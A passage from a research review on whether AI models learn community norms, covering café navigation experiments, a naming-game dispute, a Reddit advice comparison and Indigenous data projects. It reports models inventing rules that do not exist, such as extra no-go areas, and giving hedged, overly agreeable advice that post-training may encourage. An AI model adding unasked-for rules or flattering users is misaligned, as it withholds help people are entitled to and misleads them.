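These figures are for return visits to the café. In new places, Opus 5 succeeded on 51.3% of visits and GPT-5.6 Sol on 40.7%, so most of what they had learned carried over. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 24.0% of visits in the café and 16.7% elsewhere. None of the four small open models got above 4% in either setting.

The last column shows that following a norm was much easier for GPT-5.6 Sol than discovering it. Opus 5 completed nearly all of the errands, often while breaking the norm, so the errands were not the obstacle either.

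People reached 88.0%, but this figure is a poor measure of how well an ordinary person would do, because Li and colleagues reported only the best performance on each norm. They recruited 50 people and gave each of them two norms from a set of 25, an average of four people per norm. If each person had a 40% chance of mastering a given norm, at least one of the four would master it about 87% of the time. An average participant could therefore have done worse than Opus 5. The figure does show that people can solve the tasks, and Li and colleagues use it only for that purpose.

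### Learning from other customers

Models made most of their progress in the first 50 turns. After that they kept breaking norms, but their guesses hardly improved. Li and colleagues found that a model's guess improved most after its own breaches, less after other customers' breaches, and hardly at all after it watched customers behave acceptably. Human participants mostly reported learning from watching others, or from both others' breaches and their own.

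In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that customers must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between turns 40 and 96, other customers made 173 such moves and nobody received a penalty, but the model kept this conclusion until it received a penalty itself.

One unpunished move should already have raised doubts. Even if the café had punished only one breach in ten, the chance of seeing 173 breaches in a row go unpunished would have been about one in 80 million. GPT-5.6 Sol did not use this evidence, which is the same kind that the newcomer in the care home lounge gets when somebody sits in the chair by the window and nobody objects.

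The design of the experiment may explain part of this. The researchers told the model in words whenever it broke the norm, and kept a list of its recent breaches in its memory. Crosses beside other customers appeared only in that turn's picture, so the model had to notice them and write them down to remember them. Its memory of everything else went back only ten turns. A model with a full log of who did what and what happened as a result might have learned more from other customers.

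Li and colleagues also trained simpler programs that started with no knowledge of language or cafés and learned only from points gained and lost. Each program trained for a million turns under a single norm, but the two designs achieved joint success on only 8.0% and 12.7% of later visits to the café. Both waited on more than half their turns, and did nothing but wait on about a fifth of their visits. Without penalties for breaches and collisions, one design completed every errand but succeeded without a breach on only 6.7% of visits. The programs seem mainly to have learned from the penalties to stay still. They learned much less than Opus 5 despite taking part in the community for far longer, presumably because they had no general knowledge to help them interpret a penalty.

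### Training a model to find norms

Li and colleagues tried to train a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to discover norms better. They trained it on 33 of the norms and held back 17 of similar kinds for testing. The most successful training combined exercises in choosing a permitted move and in judging whether another customer's move broke the norm.

The model became much better at the exercises, even for norms it had never seen. Its accuracy at choosing moves rose from 26% to 57%, and its accuracy at judging other customers' moves rose from 53%, little better than guessing, to 84%. But when it had to spend 200 turns in the café and work out a norm held back from training, its joint success rose only from zero to 13.7% (7 of 51 visits). It still hardly changed its guesses after watching other customers.

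Each exercise gave the model a single moment in a visit, along with the history up to that point. In the café, the model also had to decide where to go, notice what was relevant, and carry its guess forward between turns. The gap between the two results resembles the gap between a care worker's results on the written and observed parts of an induction. The gap may be smaller for larger models, since a model of this size struggles even to finish its errands, completing only 44% of its goals after the most successful training.

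### Telling a norm from a habit

The two research teams seem to disagree about imitation. Wynn and colleagues describe models as indiscriminate copiers, while Li and colleagues conclude that simple imitation doesn't explain their best results. To test for imitation, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been perfect and gave all the other customers an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model remained perfect on six and never mistook the habit for the norm.

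| | *Reading the Room* | *NormGym* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Small and mid-sized, such as Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Task | Writing messages | Moving around a café |
| Who had the habit | Individual agents | All the other customers |
| What the researchers counted | Messages that copied any habit | Visits with the errand done and the norm kept |
| Result | Widespread copying | No loss on six of eight norms |

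Much of the disagreement comes from the last two rows. In Li and colleagues' test, a customer can copy the others' pauses and still finish its errand and keep the norm, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have copied the pauses on every visit and scored 100%. In the discussion group, a newcomer could also follow the rule and add a star, but Wynn and colleagues would have counted that as copying. Li and colleagues' test therefore shows that the habit seldom stopped the model from following the norm, but it doesn't show that the model refrained from copying the habit.

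The choice of norms also favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, because the test left out every norm it had difficulty with. Both of its failures were on norms that forbade using a particular door. In one of them, it attributed the other customers' pauses to rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

Li and colleagues also report a result closer to what Wynn and colleagues found. They split each model's final guess into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol compare these with the true norm. Opus 5, the most successful model, often listed four or more rules for a café that had one. Of its rules, 43% were neither in the norm nor implied by it, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. For example, when the norm was that the queue should bend to the left, Opus 5 identified this rule but also listed a special exit route and several no-go areas.

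So models in both experiments tended to infer more rules than existed. A stronger model may be less likely to miss the real norm among the extra ones, but finding out whether stronger models also copy less would require testing GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5 in the discussion group. Extra rules could be harmful in a care home, where a robot that wrongly inferred no-go areas might avoid the corridor outside Mr Hughes's room.

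### Conventions that models create

In both experiments, the norm existed before the newcomer arrived. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied whether a population of models can form a convention of its own. In each round of its version of the "naming game", two agents each choose a label, such as F or J, without knowing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the labels match and loses 50 if they don't. The agents then meet new partners. They see only the history of their own rounds, and nobody tells them that they belong to a larger population.

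Populations of Llama and Claude models settled on a shared label. A small group of agents that always used a different label could overturn an established convention. Some populations favoured one label even though their members had shown no preference when tested alone.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may have been repeating material about such games from their training data. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Fewer predicted what the whole population would do. Barrie and Törnberg also point out that the simulation itself narrows an agent's options to the last label that matched, which makes further matches more likely.

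The original researchers answered in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When they asked models how many players were involved, the models always answered two. An agent that believes this has good reason to stick with the first label that works. But if Ana and Ben settle on F, Carl and Dina settle on J, and all four stick to their labels, the group will never agree. Knowing the standard strategy for two players therefore cannot explain agreement across a population, and it would not lead agents to abandon an established label under pressure from a minority. In some populations of Llama 3.1 70B, the agents even switched from one label to another without such a minority.

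The reply is convincing about the choice of label, since an agent could not learn from training text whether its own population would settle on F or J and had to find out by playing. The objection may still be right about the strategy, because models are trained on text that describes people repeating what works. The general skill of coordinating could then come from text and the particular convention from interaction. This fits the view that systems learn general norms from data but not local ones.

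A shared label is a very minimal norm, however. The game automatically deducts points when two labels differ, and nobody criticises an agent for its choice. If everyone had chosen J, it would not have been wrong in any sense. A norm of knowing is different, because a whole shift could agree to chart drinks that nobody saw and still break it.

### What participation contributed

The experiments by Wynn and colleagues and by Li and colleagues show that current models can take part in a community without learning its norms. The causal claim is that participation is necessary for learning them, so these results don't refute it. Neither team tested that claim, which would require comparing a newcomer that acts in the community with one that only reads a complete record of what its members did and how others responded.

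Some of their results bear indirectly on whether data alone is enough. Direct Edit did best in the discussion group by learning from other agents' messages alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was more than twice as successful after reading a statement of the norm as after 200 turns of trying to discover it. Both results suggest that text can replace participation, at least when somebody has already written the norm down or the relevant conduct is easy to see. The finding that models learn mostly from their own breaches suggests the opposite. If this remains true when models can better remember other people's breaches, a model that only watched would learn very little.

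The newcomers also had little time to learn, whereas a care worker would expect to need more than one shift. Nobody updated the newcomers' parameters, so they could learn only by taking notes and consulting recent history. The arbitrary norms made the task harder too. In other respects the experiments were easier than real life. The norms stayed the same, the established agents always followed them (except for one customer who didn't know the norm), and penalties in the café were immediate and visible to everyone.

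None of the norms in these experiments concerned knowledge or care. The discussion group withheld its reasoning from a newcomer because of a missing check mark, rather than because the newcomer had claimed more than it had grounds for. This matters because norms of knowledge have a purpose that a newcomer can learn. If a system records "drank his tea" when somebody only poured the tea, a nurse can object and explain that she uses the chart to decide whether to call a doctor. The system could then work out that it also shouldn't record a tablet as taken if nobody saw the patient take it. Nobody could give such an explanation for a zigzag queue, and the newcomers couldn't ask for one. They also couldn't dispute a penalty or penalise anyone else, so they took part in the community only in a narrow sense.

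Learning norms of care would also require a different kind of feedback. When Beth brought Mr Hughes his tea, her colleagues would probably have approved, and no red cross would have appeared beside her. Only Mr Hughes could tell her that the tea hadn't helped. A newcomer that learned only from the group's sanctions would have kept bringing it to him.

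## Field studies in communities

The groups in those experiments were created only to test models. Other researchers have studied communities that already had norms of knowledge and care. Some compared models' conduct with what a community approves of, and others asked members what they would accept from a machine. None compared a system that took part in a community with one that only read its records, so these studies provide only indirect evidence about the causal claim. They are better evidence of what members think a norm requires.

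### Advice that Reddit users voted for

On the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice, people describe a problem with a partner, and other users reply and vote on the replies. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compares this advice with that of language models. Van Nuenen collected posts from October 2025 to January 2026 and kept the 11,565 that had at least one substantial reply with a good score. He gave the text of each post, without instructions, to four inexpensive models and compared their answers with the highest-voted reply.

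One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and had started timing her trips to the grocery store. The top reply called this controlling behaviour, said she was allowed to have friends, and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano wrote that her frustration was understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries, and perhaps couples counselling.

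The models used terms such as "red flag" about as often as the commenters did, but were less likely to then tell the person what to do. Van Nuenen calls this recognition without authorisation. He measured it mainly by counting words. The "leave ratio" counts words about leaving, such as "divorce" and "walk away", and words about staying, such as "stay" and "compromise", and gives the share that are about leaving. An answer with only leaving words would score 1.

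| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 posts with strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit reply | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Counting words is crude, but two people also compared 50 pairs of answers by hand. Whenever both saw a clear difference, they agreed on which answer leaned more towards leaving.

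In the 153 posts, at least 70% of the substantial replies contained words about leaving. The gap between models and commenters was wider in these posts. Van Nuenen argues that if the models held back because they were unsure, they would hold back least in cases like these. He infers that they have a limit on how directive they will be, however clear the case.

The figures don't quite support a ceiling. All four models leaned further towards leaving on these posts than on posts in general, and in both columns their average is slightly more than half the commenters' figure. Van Nuenen also picked the posts because their replies favoured leaving, which guaranteed a high figure for the commenters but not for the models. A fairer test uses 891 posts that all four models classified as involving some kind of harm. On these, the commenters' ratio was 0.64 and the models' was 0.39. The gap of 0.25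 is slightly smaller than the gap of about 0.28 across all posts. The models' advice does shift with the seriousness of the case, but it still leans towards leaving much less than the commenters' does.

The models also used the language of therapy for nearly every subject, while commenters used it for some and hardly at all for others. When somebody asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, the top commenter suggested dividing it in proportion to income, but one model's answer was about honouring one's own boundaries around financial security.

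### A norm missed or a norm replaced

The models may never have learned this community's norm properly. All four are small or cheap, and van Nuenen acknowledges that leading models might behave differently. Pretraining data also mixes Reddit replies with advice from counsellors, magazines and self-help books, so a model may learn an average that matches no community's norm. Alternatively, the models may have learned the norm well enough, and post-training then taught them to follow a different one. Raters may prefer answers that sound kind, and few developers want their models blamed for ending marriages.

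Van Nuenen tried to separate these explanations by asking the models to answer 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would. This closed 38% of the gap in advice to leave and 48% of the gap in hedging. DeepSeek even wrote "DUMP HER". The models had therefore learned something about the norm that they don't apply by default.

GPT-4.1-nano still hedged when instructed to imitate the forum, and on one measure the instruction made the models less like it. Van Nuenen counted phrases that give permission to act, such as "you can leave", and phrases that only offer sympathy or affirmation, such as "you deserve better". Commenters used about five permission phrases for each phrase of sympathy or affirmation, while the models used about one for every four. This gap grew by 77% when the models imitated the forum. They copied its bluntness more easily than its habit of telling people what they were free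 to do.

Post-training is therefore a good explanation of DeepSeek's default answers, but the test doesn't settle whether it also explains GPT-4.1-nano's. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions, as Shapira and colleagues did with games, would be more informative. Asking models to predict the top reply would also help, by showing whether they could describe the norm even if they didn't act on it. The evidence doesn't show that any developer deliberately chose the gentler norm. It could be an unplanned result of rewarding supportive answers, much as ratings can encourage excessive agreement.

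There might also be good reasons for a chatbot to follow a different norm from the forum's, and van Nuenen does not treat the forum as a model of good advice. Commenters hear one side of the story and can't tell whether the poster has anywhere to go or follow up to learn whether their advice helped. They agree most when a story is familiar. Controlling behaviour accounts for 28% of the posts with strong agreement but only 8% of all posts. A poster can also read several replies and see where they conflict, while a chatbot gives her only one.

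The models' caution also has drawbacks. A woman whose husband times her shopping has probably already been told to try to see his side, and it may not be safe for her to have the open conversation the models suggest. Somebody who knew her could find out whether it was safe to talk to him, or to leave.

### What peer specialists add

Peer specialists are people with their own experience of mental illness or addiction who support others in similar situations. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), Peng, Raman and colleagues worked with a peer-run organisation in New Jersey that was considering an AI system for recommending services. They held nine group workshops and two individual interviews, with 16 peer specialists and 10 service users. Participants discussed comic strips that showed how a specialist might use a language model during a session.

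Their comments centred on what Peng and colleagues call relational authority. A service user may follow a peer's guidance because the peer has been through something similar, shares responsibility for what happens and keeps turning up. A doctor's authority, by contrast, rests largely on a qualification.

Lived experience adds information, among other things. Participants described models recommending services in another town that no bus goes to, or assuming that everyone has a phone. Advice to sleep eight hours is useless to someone who doesn't know where she will sleep tonight. One specialist asked a model how to contact a housing authority, checked each detail it gave, and found two wrong web addresses, a street address that didn't seem to exist and a phone number that no longer worked.

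Many of the remedies participants proposed were better texts. They wanted experienced peers to write instructions for the model, and staff to maintain a list of local services showing who had entered each item. They also wanted the model to learn the community's vocabulary, in which people are "service users" and never "patients". These proposals assume that a model can learn much of what peers know if peers write it down and keep it up to date. That counts somewhat against the causal claim, although one specialist insisted that the easiest way to learn about a service was to ask the people who used it.

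Accountability is harder to supply in writing. If a model invented an answer, one specialist said, it would "a hundred percent lessen the trust" between the specialist and the person seeking help. The service user would suffer the consequences and the specialist would get the blame, while the model would lose nothing. Participants wanted specialists to admit such errors immediately, explain them, work out a correction together and repair the relationship. A model could write a good apology and explanation, but the service user would still decide whether to trust the specialist again based on everything else the specialist had done for her.

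One service user did not think a human was always preferable, and saw an advantage in a system that has no feelings and just returns an answer when a peer needs a moment. The same person hoped a model could explain what to do when nobody at the Social Security office answered the phone.

Workshops are a good way to learn what people would object to, which on Hadfield's theory is a large part of learning their norms, but they give poor evidence of how a system would behave or how much harm it would do. The participants responded to drawings, and the researchers demonstrated a working chatbot only briefly, to groups that needed a concrete example. None of the ten service users had ever used generative AI during peer support.

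The study's design may also have influenced the answers. The comics came with examples of risks and remedies, and the organisation had already committed to exploring the technology, so participants had less reason to ask whether it should. Specialists have a professional interest in concluding that nothing can replace lived experience. They may still be right, but researchers would have to follow real sessions and see whether people came back after an error to test their prediction about trust.

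### A proposed "AI Elder"

In an Indigenous-led project in Australia, Carlson and Worrell asked similar questions about cultural knowledge. For *Relational Futures*, they surveyed 36 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people online and held yarning circles with 22. Yarning circles are group conversations in which people share stories and experiences, and Indigenous researchers often use them instead of formal interviews.

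*‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) describes a study in which researchers showed participants an AI-generated picture of an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear and asked whether an "AI Elder" could be useful, for example to people reconnecting with their culture. The researchers also invited participants to imagine AI built around care, cultural knowledge and responsibility to community instead of speed. The paper reports that participants bluntly asked whom such an Elder would speak for, whom it would answer to, and how it could have any real relationship with the community.

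Carlson and Worrell explain that Elders hold knowledge, but people trust them because of their relationships, responsibilities and accountability over many years. On this view, some knowledge comes with duties and authority that a correct copy lacks. When an Elder tells a story about a place, for example, she may have to judge whether this listener should hear it yet, and her community can hold her responsible if she judges badly. A system that could repeat everything she had ever said about the place, word for word, could still tell the story without anybody having made that judgement.

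In an interview with The Spinoff about Māori leadership in technology, Shedlock says that the meaning of knowledge shifts when nobody in the community has vouched for it as right and true. A pharmacist may similarly refuse a photocopied prescription, even if it names the right drug and dose, because she needs to know that a doctor who can answer for it wants this patient to have the drug now.

If this is correct, better data would not help, because the copy contains no error to fix. The argument supports the constitutive claim, but only about authority. A system might still teach people a lot about a culture. The argument doesn't rule out copies either. A community can treasure a recording of an Elder who has died, and somebody looks after it, knows where it came from and can decide who should hear it.

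Carlson and Worrell go further and hold that AI cannot be accountable or have obligations at all. But some of the participants' questions could be answered in a particular case. A community could appoint guardians to decide what a system may tell people and to take responsibility for its mistakes, though the system still wouldn't be an Elder.

The study had too few participants to establish what Indigenous Australians in general think, and Carlson and Worrell call the findings initial. A picture of a robotic-looking Elder may also have provoked a stronger reaction than a modest archive search tool would have. According to Bledsoe (2026), in *Been briefed*, participants still saw potential in the technology for reviving languages and for getting past institutional barriers to services. One participant's biggest worry was being left behind. *Relational futures* reflects both attitudes by recommending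 Indigenous leadership in governing AI and clear limits on its use in care, so that people remain accountable.

### Māori speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows what guardianship can look like. It had decades of radio recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted software that could transcribe them. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how Te Hiku collected the extra speech it needed. Te Hiku first explained the project to elders, won their support and recorded them reading phrases aloud. It then appealed to everyone else, including children and people learning Māori as a second language. Within ten days, more than 2,500 people had signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of speech.

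Contributors keep ownership of their recordings. Te Hiku releases its tools under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. According to The Spinoff, the licence forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, says in IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that "in the digital world, data is like land." He fears that Indigenous people who lose control of their data will be landless in the digital world too.

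IC Magazine puts the accuracy of Te Hiku's 2021 model at 92%, higher than systems from international technology companies. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, attributes the comparison to Time magazine. The percentage alone doesn't indicate whose speech the test used or how hard the test was, so it is weak evidence that community control made the model more accurate. It does show that asking permission and restricting use did not prevent good results.

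The Japan Times (2023) reported that OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recognition system, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. It also reported that Indigenous experts objected to companies harvesting such data without consent. Their objection concerns consent, so even perfect transcription would not resolve it.

Control and accuracy are still connected, because somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. Jones told the NZ Herald (2024) that global companies accept a much lower standard of Māori pronunciation, and that no proficient speakers help make their tools. Even proficient speakers don't share one standard. 1News' *What is real?* (2025) reports on a project that gives individual *iwi*, or tribes, an AI voice in their own dialect. The word for "to listen" is usually *whakarongo*, but in the Ngāpuhi dialect it is *hakarongo*. A pronunciation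 tool trained on all dialects together might mark a Ngāpuhi child's *hakarongo* as a mistake.

Medical AI can also fail when its training data comes from a different community. Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues reviewed 53 studies. In *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (2026), they describe an eye-screening system that gave many Aboriginal patients false positives. Its developers had trained it only on data from Chinese clinics, and it probably failed to allow for differences in retinal pigment. These errors could have occurred even if the training data was entirely accurate about the patients it came from.

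Te Hiku's model learned to recognise spoken Māori words such as *whakarongo* from recordings, without speakers having to hold it to account. People from the community chose the recordings, set the standard and decided who may use the result, but the model itself did not take part. This supports the view that data can be enough to learn a norm of speech, provided that somebody who knows the norm has chosen the data. The case is weaker evidence about norms of care, where a system has to find out whether it has helped.

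### Small systems that a community can switch off

Te Hiku is also working on a platform that would let smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Audrey Tang and Caroline Green want something similar for AI systems that advise people or help them make decisions together. In a speech at Oxford in March 2026, Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, called such a system a Kami, after the spirits in Japanese tradition that each belong to one place. Tang said that a river's Kami, for example, does not manage the forest.

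A school, a clinic and a trade union would each have its own Kami, which its members could inspect, dispute and replace. Tang and a collaborator, Tenzin Yangtso, keep one on a small computer that works without an internet connection. They shaped it with their published writing, their private arguments and disagreements they had chosen not to settle too quickly.

Civic AI sets six requirements for such systems. The first four correspond to the phases of care that Beth went through with Mr Hughes. The fifth, solidarity, corresponds to Tronto's further phase, "caring with", and requires open standards and the freedom to leave. The sixth, symbiosis, requires that people can hand over a system's work or shut the system down. Of the six, responsiveness, which corresponds to care-receiving, may be the most demanding. Tang wants people harmed by a system to be able to force a repair, using public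 logs, citizen-led evaluations and appeals. Under this rule, if the system in Mr Hughes's care home described him as "difficult", he or his daughter could see the entry, dispute it and make the home correct both the entry and its cause.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* says that a system should put healthy relationships ahead of its own survival. Under the proposal, developers can keep using other safety methods, which the institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* calls indispensable.

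Local systems would handle a community's rules better than a general chatbot, because members could tell the system about rules like the one protecting Edna's chair and update it when a rule changed. Tang concedes that many small systems would be less efficient than one large system, but thinks the large system would be a single point of failure.

Owning a system may give a community less control than it appears to. A small group could rarely afford to pretrain a model, so it would probably start with one that a developer had trained on text from elsewhere. Its members could inspect their own additions more easily than the assumptions already in the model. A community can also have bad norms, or disagree about whose norms count. If the night staff all chart drinks that nobody saw residents take, and they also correct the system, it will learn to do the same. Tang's requirement of attentiveness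 involves looking for people who have gone unseen, in this case the residents, but somebody outside the night shift would have to enforce it.

### The Taiwanese scam advertisements

Tang's main example concerns scam advertisements that flooded Taiwan's internet in 2024 and used faked faces and voices of trusted public figures. The numbers given here are Tang's own. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected people and chose 447 participants by lottery to match the population. They met online in 44 groups of about ten, while an AI system transcribed the discussions, sorted the arguments and pointed out where people agreed. The main package of recommendations was endorsed by 85% of participants, and the rest said they could live with it. Within a year, scam advertisements that impersonated somebody had fallen by 94%.

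Tang attributes the fall to giving people a voice, not to a smarter filter. The participants discussed how platforms should verify advertisers and who should be liable when somebody loses money to a deepfake. If the government then imposed such rules on platforms, enforcement could have produced most of the fall, whoever proposed them. Platforms might also have acted on their own, or scammers might have switched to advertisements that impersonated nobody. Separating these possibilities would require an independent count of all scam advertisements and a comparison with places that adopted similar rules without consulting citizens.

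Even if the figures are right, they are about people making norms with help from AI. The system took notes and organised arguments, but it did not have to learn or follow what the citizens decided.

Tang's Kami had a larger role in another deliberation, where it argued from Tronto's ideas about care. On the platform used, people teach AI agents their views, and the agents then look for a position that most of them can accept. Tang reports that hundreds of agents took part and that 85% converged on aligning AI through democratic processes instead of fixed values. This comes closer to an AI system helping to revise a norm, but agreement among the agents does not show that the people they represent agree. A person might be surprised by what her agent conceded, and the norm would change only if people like her accepted the result.

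### Acquiring norms or being governed

A system like this might acquire its community's norms, or people who have those norms might merely govern it. Suppose Mr Hughes's daughter objects to the word "difficult" and staff delete it. A week later, a new resident shouts whenever anyone brings out the hoist, and the system writes that she is uncooperative. Staff correct that too. If this continues, the home's notes will follow the norm, but only because staff keep enforcing it on the system.

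Suppose that after the first correction the system writes that the new resident seems frightened of the hoist and suggests asking her about it, though nobody told it to do so in her case. It has learned to act on the norm, at least in cases like these, and the correction helped. It may not have needed the correction, since a good explanation in its instructions might have had the same effect.

The daughter can ask the system for its reasons, and Civic AI would let her insist on a repair. But she can compel only the home's managers, who can retrain the system or switch it off. The managers can answer for the system, as Schlangen recommends, but that doesn't make the system itself answerable.

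A system controlled by people may still have norms. Inspectors and managers also control what Beth does, and the home can dismiss her. But Beth can tell an inspector that a rule is foolish, complain when a colleague ignores a sensible one, and sometimes get the rule changed. A Kami could make the same arguments, as Tang's did. Under Civic AI, people would still decide whether to listen, and the system should accept being switched off if they decide against it. That is reasonable for a system nobody yet has strong grounds to trust, but it means the Kami would have much less say over the norms than other members do.

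With fairly little effort, the home could test how much its system had learned. For a month, staff could correct the notes that people rely on, withhold the corrections from the system, and count how many they had to make for residents it had never written about.
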